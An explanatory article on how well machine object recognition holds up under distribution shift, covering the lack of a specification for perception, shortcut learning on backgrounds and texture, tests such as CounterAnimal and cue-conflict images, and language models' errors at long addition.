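# Robustness of machine object recognition under unusual conditions

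## Why recognising an object is harder to program than arithmetic

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows, such as a dog, a kettle or a person stepping off a kerb. Nearly all the programs that do this today are models that learned from example images people had labelled or captioned. They usually do very well on new images that resemble those examples. They do worse on images that differ, for example because of fog, blur, an odd camera angle, or a chair lying on its side in a field. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the kinds of images a model learned from and the kinds it is later given. An image of a kind that was absent, or almost absent, from the training examples is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. *Robustness* is how well a model's accuracy holds up under distribution shift.

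People don't worry that a pocket calculator will fail on unfamiliar sums, because it gets them right even though most of the sums they type in are ones it has never calculated before.

### A rule for every sum

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) describe the schoolbook method of long addition in *AI-rithmetic*, which is to line up the two numbers on the right, add the digits column by column from right to left, and carry a one to the next column whenever a column comes to more than 9. For 478 + 256, the first column gives 8 + 6 = 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. The second gives 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. The third gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 734.

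Column-by-column addition gives the right answer for numbers of any length, including numbers that nobody has ever added. Two digits and a carry add up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1, and each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A person could check all 200 in an afternoon. If the digits written so far and the waiting carry are correct after some number of columns, the addition rule makes them correct after one more.

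Engineers can go further and prove that a chip follows such a rule. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings, and a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. A checking program then determines whether the system meets the specification, and typically gives an example of the failure if it doesn't. The specification for whole-number division fits on one line. The quotient times the divisor, plus a remainder smaller than the divisor, must equal the number being divided. Intel missed an error in the first version of its Pentium processor, which very rarely divided two numbers wrongly. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (2017) puts the company's loss at $475 million. Nobody could dispute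 that the chip was faulty, because division has a definition.

### No such rule for a pedestrian

Part of a self-driving car's software has to tell people from other objects. Seshia and colleagues ask, "What is the specification for such a module?" and have no ready answer. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that defining a pedestrian as a thing with a head, a torso, arms and legs doesn't help, because nobody can specify those parts either. It is hard to say which patterns of pixels are a leg, for example, when legs may be in jeans, under a long coat, or hidden from the camera behind a parked car.

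*CAMUS* (2019) argues that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but only a few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. Anyone who could read the number and position of pedestrians off any image without error would already have solved the problem and would not need a specification. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for perception extremely difficult, "if not impossible".

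People tried to write the rules for recognising objects by hand. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned a vision system for summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build. By the end of July, the system was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face in one plain colour or texture, against an even background. In August, it was to move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, then tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones, and Papert hoped for "a real landmark" in pattern recognition. The method was a list of rules, each pairing a pattern with an action. For example, a cylinder shows one smooth convex face and another with four edges, in the order straight, convex, straight, concave, with the opposite edges parallel.

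That rule works for a cylinder, which has a geometric definition, but a cup has none. Some cups have handles and some don't, and any cup may look like a circle from directly above.

Researchers have proposed two ways to work around the missing definition. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, without writing a separate specification for the recognition module. *CAMUS* uses simulators, in which the programmer places the pedestrians and therefore knows where they are. Both approaches are useful for testing, but neither defines a pedestrian in a real photograph, and a proof that relies on a simulator covers only pedestrians as that simulator draws them.

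A trained network is a procedure for recognising objects. It is a long, fixed series of multiplications and additions that a person with enough paper could work through by hand. But nobody has a way to write that procedure from a definition, or a definition to check it against.

### Many scenes, one image

Recognising an object is hard partly because a photograph holds too little information to determine what it shows. According to the textbook account, as summarised in Warren's *Information Is Where You Find It* (2021), predicting the flat image that a three-dimensional scene will produce is essentially a solved problem, but inferring the scene from the image has no unique solution because infinitely many scenes could have produced the same image.

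When a round disc turns away from a viewer, for example, its outline narrows to an ellipse whose width divided by its height is the cosine of the angle of turn. *Task Dependent Effects of Head Orientation on Perceived Gaze Direction* works out this formula for the iris of an eye that looks to one side. The cosine of 60 degrees is one half, so at a distance that makes perspective negligible, a round disc turned by 60 degrees has the same outline as an elliptical plate half as wide as it is tall, seen head-on. Any number of plates in between, less round than the disc and turned less, also have this outline.

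People can almost always tell a circular coin seen at an angle from an ellipse seen head-on, though apparently with slightly more difficulty than when the coin faces them. In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone review ten experiments in which people had to find a head-on ellipse next to a distracting object, usually a circular coin. They took longer when the coin was turned at an angle than when it faced them. With real objects and free viewing, they still chose correctly 97.2% of the time when the coin was turned, compared with 98.4% when it faced them. Johannes Burge and Tyler Burge object that turning a coin changes other things too, so the delay is not evidence about perceived shape.

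How does anyone choose between the disc and the plate? With knowledge from outside the image, such as the fact that round plates are far more common than elliptical ones. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2011), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who called perception "unconscious inference", and they give it a modern form with Bayes' theorem. Write S for the scene and I for the image. Then

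P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I)

The probability of a scene given the image depends on how likely that scene is to produce the image (the likelihood) and on how common the scene is (the prior).

Suppose that 1% of the shapes along a road are pedestrians. A camera picks up a blurred upright silhouette of a sort that appears for 60% of pedestrians and for 2% of other shapes, such as posts and bushes. Is it a person? Out of 1,000 shapes, 10 are pedestrians, and 6 of those give the silhouette. Of the other 990, about 20 give it as well. That makes about 26 silhouettes, of which 6 are people:

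P(pedestrian | silhouette) = (0.60 × 0.01) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0060 / 0.0258 ≈ 23%

This silhouette is thirty times as common among pedestrians as among other things, but it is still probably not a pedestrian, because so few of the shapes in this scene are pedestrians. At a school gate at home time, where perhaps 10% of shapes are pedestrians, the same calculation gives this silhouette a 77% chance of being one.

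The more probable interpretation is also not always the best one to act on. Kersten and colleagues include the seriousness of different mistakes in the calculation. Braking for a bush delays the car by only a few seconds, so a 23% chance is enough reason to slow down. They also point out that an observer who reasons this way does best on average but still gets some images wrong. That average is over the world the priors describe, so priors from a motorway will work badly outside a school.

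*The case against probabilistic inference* accepts that infinitely many layouts fit one retinal image but rejects the idea that the visual system picks the most probable. Warren, following the psychologist James Gibson, finds that account circular, because if seeing requires prior knowledge of the world, it is unclear where that knowledge came from. On Gibson's view, an animal does not need to guess, because its surroundings contain complex patterns that reliably specify what it has to perceive. Warren's strongest example is the African fish *Gnathonemus petersii*, which senses objects by the distortions they cause in its own weak electric field. Each distortion varies with the object's size, material and distance, but the ratio of the steepness of its edge to its peak depends almost entirely on distance, and the fish use this ratio to judge how far away an object is. The exception is a perfect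 metal sphere, which gives the same ratio at 3 centimetres as a cube does at 4.5, so the fish misjudge its distance. This error does them no harm because such spheres are rare in the rivers where they live.

Whether the fish's rule is a prior or information may not matter much for robustness. Either way, it works in the waters where the fish evolved and goes wrong on an object from somewhere else.

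### Learning from labelled examples

Since nobody can write the rule for recognising a cup, programmers let a program find one. A program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories is a *classifier*. It receives the image as numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, each with 256 possible levels. The classifier is usually a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns those values into a probability for every label. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. Suppose the formula gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph that somebody has labelled "dog". The penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.61. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the penalty, changes them all slightly, and moves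 on to the next images. If the same photograph later gets 0.7 for "dog", its penalty has fallen to 0.36. Training repeats this over the whole collection many times.

The standard collection is *ImageNet*, a set of labelled photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 categories and roughly 1.3 million training images. No collection could cover more than a tiny fraction of all possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which allows about 10^362,500 different images.

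This comparison is a bit unfair, since nearly all of those possible images are meaningless static. But even one mug in front of one wall gives 20^6, or 64 million, different pictures if its horizontal position, vertical position, distance, two angles of view and the direction of the light can each take only 20 settings. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures for a whole category. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) identify this as the core problem, because each object can produce infinitely many images and any practical collection is small compared with the range of what could appear. Examples could never cover addition either, since there are nearly 10^60 pairs of 30-digit numbers, but addition has its 200 cases and a rule for chaining them together. A classifier has to fill the gaps between its examples with whatever regularities it happened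 to find in training.

To measure how well the model does this, researchers hold back some labelled images as a *test set* and calculate its *top-1 accuracy*, the share of those images for which its first choice of label is correct. The procedure assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from the same source, represented by a distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is its correct label. When this assumption holds, a large test set gives a precise estimate. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 0.2 of a percentage point. But the measured accuracy applies only to further images from that source.

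The distribution shift that matters most for recognition is *covariate shift*, in which the images change but the correct label for any given image does not:

P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_use(Y | X)

A dog in fog is still a dog, and the only change is that foggy dogs are more common in use than they were in training. The school gate is different if X is only the blurred silhouette, because the odds of each label for the same silhouette are different there, so P(Y | X) itself has changed.

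A model can become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs even when the right answers have stayed the same, because it learned only an approximation to them, and only where it had examples. Suppose somebody measures children between the ages of 5 and 10 and fits a straight line to their heights. The line fits well over those ages, but if it is extended to age 40 it predicts an adult more than three metres tall, even though the true relation between age and height hasn't changed.

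A test set can also be too narrow to reveal a system's weaknesses. Pinto and colleagues built a deliberately simple model that imitated only the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex and had no mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose. On Caltech101, then a standard test with 102 categories and a chance level under 1%, it scored 61% after 15 training images per category and 67% after 30, as good as or better than the best systems of the day. They then tested it on a task that should have been easier, telling computer-drawn cars from computer-drawn planes, while varying the objects' position, size and pose. As the variation grew, accuracy fell to 50%, the chance level for two categories. At one level of variation, using about fifteen times as many training images raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. People had composed most of the Caltech photographs,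 so objects appeared where photographers like to put them, and the backgrounds tended to match the category. Such a background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training and fails when conditions change.

### The main types of model

The leading recognition systems of the 2000s learned from labelled examples, but people designed the features these systems used, such as counts of the edges running in each direction. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet contest with a *convolutional network*, which learned its features directly from the pixels. Such a network slides the same small filters across the whole image to detect edges and patches of colour, then applies further filters to the results, layer after layer, until it responds to things like wheels or faces. The correct label was missing from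 the network's five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, a trained classifier that used hand-designed features. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s. He attributes the delay to hardware, because the method needed graphics processors, which researchers had only recently thought of using for AI.

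*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how a *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for an image 224 pixels square. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others, so that a patch of brown fur can count for more when another patch holds an ear. Unlike a convolutional network, which builds up from neighbouring pixels, a transformer has to learn from its data which patches are relevant to each other.

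OpenAI released *CLIP* in 2021, and the name now also refers to a family of models. CLIP learns from images and their captions, using one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, you write a caption for each option, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a kettle", and choose the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. This is called *zero-shot* recognition because the model hasn't been trained on labelled examples for that task.

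A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. Vo divides it into three parts: a visual encoder, often of the CLIP type, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The chat assistants of 2025 and 2026 that can discuss a photograph are of this type. They were trained on far more images, and far more varied ones, than the network of 2012, but they are still learned functions that contain no definition of a cup.

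### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. By 1989 a computer had calculated π to more than a billion decimal places. The longest calculation by hand, which took William Shanks several years, reached 707 places, of which only the first 527 were correct. By contrast, the best robots of the early 1970s needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

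Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain now do these things so well that we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard to us because we are bad at it.

Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the age of a skill only partly explains why it is hard to program. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do. Evolution also cannot have stored the skill of seeing ready-made. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain about 100 trillion connections, so genes can specify the brain's general design and how it learns, but not the setting of each connection. Erdil proposes instead that a skill will be hard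 for AI to match if it is old and has been under strong natural selection throughout. He thinks this surprises us because we judge a skill's difficulty by how much people differ in it, and nearly everyone sees well.

Narayanan is harsher in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objecting that nobody has tested the claim and that the usual examples are a biased sample. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and the tasks left after excluding them are bound to look like a paradox. He also finds the evolutionary explanation highly dubious. He argues that it matters more whether a task is closed, with all its rules given, like chess, or open-ended.

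This objection to *forecasting* with the paradox seems right, and the best evidence is recognition itself, which went from a stock example of a hard problem to routine work within a few years of 2012. The narrower historical observation that programmers could write down rules for arithmetic but not for seeing still holds. Explaining it doesn't require a theory of evolution, because arithmetic has a short specification and there is none for what a cup looks like. Narayanan's dividing line has held up less well. In January 2026 he counted expert reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research as still very much unsolved. A month later, Bie and colleagues could already point to language models that had won medals at international mathematics competitions and were helping mathematicians settle open problems, and the models of late 2026 do a great deal of open-ended work well.

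### Machines that slip at addition

The same language models are unreliable at long addition. Bie and colleagues asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of random numbers from 1 to 100 digits long, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell markedly as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits.

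Most of the errors were of two kinds. Sometimes a model misaligned the numbers by one or more digits before adding them. GPT-5 mostly erred in this way, and it did better when the length was a multiple of three, very likely because its software reads digits in groups of three. At other times a model carried a one when a column came to 9, or failed to carry when it came to 10. These borderline carry errors seemed to be independent. If each borderline carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has around 20, and a 1% chance of error at each lowers the chance of a correct answer to 82%. When Gemini could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and nearly all of its errors disappeared. The few that remained came from not using the tool or from miscopying its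 answer.

Arithmetic differs from recognition because somebody has specified a procedure for it, while recognition relies on a function that a system has learned. The difference is not between machines and people, since people also make arithmetic mistakes, as William Shanks did. A learned function can be unreliable even on a task that has a perfect rule. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on additions of up to a certain number of digits fail catastrophically with one digit more. This is a pure case of covariate shift, because the correct answer to a sum does not depend on which sums were in the training data. Models do worse at multiplication. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the leading models stayed above 50% for numbers of up to 8 digits, and that every model failed at 15.

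*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small language models. Some of the added layers work out which columns produce a carry and which pass one along, and the last sets each digit of the answer. The agent could practise only on numbers of up to 12 digits. On a hidden test with numbers of up to 30 digits, the written procedure got all 3,000 problems right in each of ten sessions. One of the two original models, and a copy of it trained on the same practice material, both lost accuracy as the numbers got longer. The written procedure has not been proved correct for every input, and random test numbers seldom contain the runs of digits most likely to expose a fault.

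## Reliance on texture, background and other shortcuts

During training, a network that labels a photograph "cow" receives the same low penalty whether it relied on the animal or the field behind it.

### Why training favours any feature that predicts the label

Suppose a network is learning to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of photographs of each. In these training photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The network can detect only the colour of the ground and the outline of the animal. The outline identifies the right animal only 90% of the time, because some animals are lying down or half hidden.

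When the training program processes a photograph of a cow on grass, it strengthens the link from green ground to the answer "cow" because this reduces the penalty. A photograph of a cow on sand weakens that link, but there are 19 cows on grass for every cow on sand. The link from a cow's outline to "cow" also grows, with nine photographs strengthening it for every one that weakens it. The grass is therefore the better predictor, and nothing in the process marks the outline as part of the animal and the grass as scenery.

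In a set of photographs where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, a rule that looks only at the ground scores 95%, and a rule that looks only at the animal's outline scores 90%. Both scores stay the same on new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test set makes the ground rule look better. If the backgrounds are reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the ground rule scores 5% and the outline rule still scores 90%. This is covariate shift, because the mix of images changes but the correct label for each image does not.

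Learning both features doesn't solve the problem. If their errors are independent, green ground multiplies the odds of a cow by 19 and a cow's outline multiplies them by 9. A cow's outline on green ground therefore gives odds of 171 to 1. On sand, the same outline gives odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of a cow, so the network answers "camel". The best possible rule for the training photographs therefore classifies by the ground alone, and its accuracy drops to 5% when the backgrounds are reversed. Learning the outline still lowers the training penalty because it makes the network's probabilities more accurate, so a network may learn well what a cow looks like and still misclassify nearly every cow on a beach. With the best probabilities available, the average penalty is 0.33 using the outline alone, 0.20 using the ground alone and 0.12 using both.

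Some features are also easier to learn than others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the usual training methods favour simple functions, and that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart equally well by shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the stars and moons moved. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

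Training on more data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut. For example, a million more photographs of cows on grass would only give the model a more precise estimate of how well grass predicts cows.

### How to tell that a model uses a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by seeing subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

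The same method works on networks. The experimenter changes the suspected feature, leaves the object alone, and checks whether the network's answer changes. If this involves editing the picture, the experimenter should also test a control picture with the same amount of editing, in case the editing itself causes the errors.

A drop in accuracy on data from a new source is only weak evidence that a network relies on shortcuts. One network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data, but this could have had many causes, such as different machines or sicker patients. Stronger evidence of a shortcut was that the network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans. The hospital and its rate of pneumonia were enough to predict the diagnosis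 reasonably well.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

The best-known demonstration with cows is anecdotal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

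Their main experiment used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network on photographs taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. The network named the wrong animal in 19.1% of images taken at those same sites on odd-numbered days, and in 41.0% of images from nine new sites in the same region with the same kinds of animal.

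This is good evidence that the network did not generalise to new places, but it doesn't show that the network was using the background, because a new site also differs in camera position, lighting and sometimes camera type. Beery and colleagues then cropped each photograph to a box around the animal, which removed most of the scenery. The error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The network was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site, so the scenery outside the box can't be the whole explanation.

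Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a better-controlled experiment by swapping backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, cut out the objects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the new background came from the object's own category, so a fish appeared on the background from another fish photograph. In the other, it came from a random category. Both versions have the ragged edges and odd lighting of a pasted picture, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

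Changing the background lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points in networks trained only on the nine categories. The worst affected network dropped from 76.2% to 54.2%. Nobody knows why the ImageNet networks depended less on the background. The effect was far larger when the background could be chosen freely. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. This is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how often such errors would happen by accident.

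Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks got about 40% to 50% right on ordinary photographs, compared with 11% by guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain usable information, but not that an ordinary network uses it. The ImageNet networks got only 12% to 21% right on background-only pictures. The experiments that swapped backgrounds established that these networks depend on them.

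A further experiment linked the dependence on backgrounds to the training data. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds did 17.3 points better on randomly swapped backgrounds than one trained on the original photographs. It did somewhat worse on the originals, where the background helps.

Another approach is to damage the background and leave the animal untouched. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes adding random noise only to regions that people judged not to be part of the object. For one set of loggerhead turtle photographs, this cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, from 96.9% to 23.1%, and that of a CLIP model from 84.6% to 30.8%. Noise can reduce a network's accuracy wherever it appears, so swapping the background is still a better test of reliance on it.

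Often a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned features of the object itself. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) kept the features that a ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet and retrained only the last layer, which combines those features into an answer. The network then depended less on backgrounds and lost hardly any accuracy on the original photographs. We would expect this from the cow and camel calculation, where the network detects the outline but gives it too little weight.

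### CLIP models and the CounterAnimal test

Training on captions instead of category labels doesn't prevent CLIP from learning shortcuts. Captions for photos of camels in deserts also include the word "camel", so the model can still associate the word with the desert background.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a test of OpenAI's CLIP on images of the same birds against different backgrounds. The model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water, but 70.1% over land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water.

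Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from real photographs. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed the unclear ones, and labelled the rest by background. They then ran one CLIP model on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

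The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Its accuracy fell by 30 points over the whole test, but some of that was inevitable because Wang and colleagues had used that model's own mistakes to pick the groups. The drop of 9 to 24 points in every other CLIP model they tried is more informative. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data lost less, but more data alone did not reliably help.

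Networks trained on ImageNet lost between 8 and 20 points on the same photographs. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that these networks were more robust to these shortcuts. The comparison is a little unfair, because a test built from one CLIP model's errors will tend to be hard for closely related models, whatever caused the errors.

It is also doubtful how much of the loss backgrounds cause. A vulture against the sky usually has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree usually has them folded and may be partly behind a branch, so the two groups differ in more than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a method that isolates the object before the model classifies it. For some CLIP models, this hardly changed the gap between the groups, which stayed at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes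 most of the loss to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models are worse at recognising animals in some natural settings than in others, but it is weaker evidence of a background shortcut than the swapped birds.

Wang and colleagues have a better argument that CLIP's training method can *create* such a shortcut. In a simplified model with one object feature and one background feature, they proved that CLIP's objective links captions to the background if it is prominent enough and appears with them often enough. They then built a dataset in which 80% of each category's training pictures had the same background colour. They trained CLIP models further on these pictures and tested them with the colours changed. The models did no better than models trained in the ordinary way on category labels.

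### The dispute over texture

A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself. Elephants have grey, wrinkled skin, so a network that relies on wrinkled skin will recognize most elephants but have trouble with a bronze statue of one.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how much convolutional networks, or CNNs, rely on texture. They first used silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had not been trained on pictures like these, so the errors might have reflected unfamiliarity rather than reliance on texture. They therefore made pictures that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

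Geirhos and colleagues made these *cue-conflict* images with a technique called style transfer. A program runs two pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, through a trained network. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's responses to that image resemble, location by location, its responses to the cat, which keeps the cat's layout. At the same time, it makes the statistics of which features occur together, regardless of location, resemble those of the elephant skin, which gives the new image its texture. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images in 16 categories. All four networks they tested had recognised every original picture.

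People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks chose from the same 16 categories. The *shape bias* is then

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

where a shape answer to the elephant-skinned cat is "cat", a texture answer is "elephant", and any other answer does not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random artworks, its shape bias rose to 81%.

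This became the standard test of whether a network sees as people do, but it is seriously flawed because its formula ignores all the images on which the network names neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images, the texture in 2% and neither in the other 90%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%.

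A score like this can also rise because a network has become worse at using texture, without getting better at using shape. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images for a large CLIP model with a shape bias of 60%. The more they blurred the images, the higher the shape bias went, though the model's weights stayed the same.

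*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that avoids this problem. It uses pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model can tell them apart only by the arrangement, and it gets credit only if it names both animals. Guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. Training on repainted pictures greatly raised the shape bias of the networks tested but had little or no effect on this score. Two vision transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, about 75%, scored 24% and 78%. The higher-scoring one had been trained on images paired with text. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance.

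Kim and colleagues also question the cue-conflict images. One of the two cues is often nearly invisible, such as the shape of a keyboard under elephant skin. People agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet categories instead of 16, they identified the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

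Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion. They point out that the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it, and that the "texture" often includes colours and bits of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

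Their alternative is to remove one kind of information at a time and see how much accuracy survives. They took 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt the shapes of its parts as well they used a 6 by 6 grid. To reduce texture they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that keeps the edges sharp, and to remove colour they turned the pictures grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written names. The results are percentages of each observer's own accuracy on the untouched photographs:

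| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without much texture but only 28% when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture. The modern training recipe greatly reduced this dependence in the same type of network, so the dependence isn't built into convolutional networks. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

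These results only partly refute the texture bias. Comparing the columns isn't quite fair, because the disruptions aren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter removes one feature completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparing observers within a column is safer. When the texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network did depend on texture much more than people do. Both experiments indicate that the older networks relied heavily on small-scale detail, though whether to call detail such as an elephant's wrinkles "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition.

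Some newer models still rely on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of images in which shape and texture conflict, and that adding guidance from language during training made them rely more on shape. However, this result comes from a version of the cue-conflict test, so the doubts about that test apply here too.

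### Real tools and printed copies

A physical object can also have a familiar shape and an unfamiliar surface. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, placed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects under a camera on a robot arm. The printed objects included a green hammer, a black frying pan and several nuts and bolts. A program cut each object out of the photograph, and eight openly available vision-language models described it in a few words.

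The researchers scored each description using CIDEr, a measure of how closely its wording matches a description written by a person. Higher scores mean a closer match. The average score of Qwen 2.5 VL, the best model on the real tools, fell from 1.43 on those tools to 0.60 on the printed objects. Gemma 3 fell from 1.26 to 0.80, and BLIP-2 from 0.94 to 0.13. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another took a black plastic bolt for a firearm.

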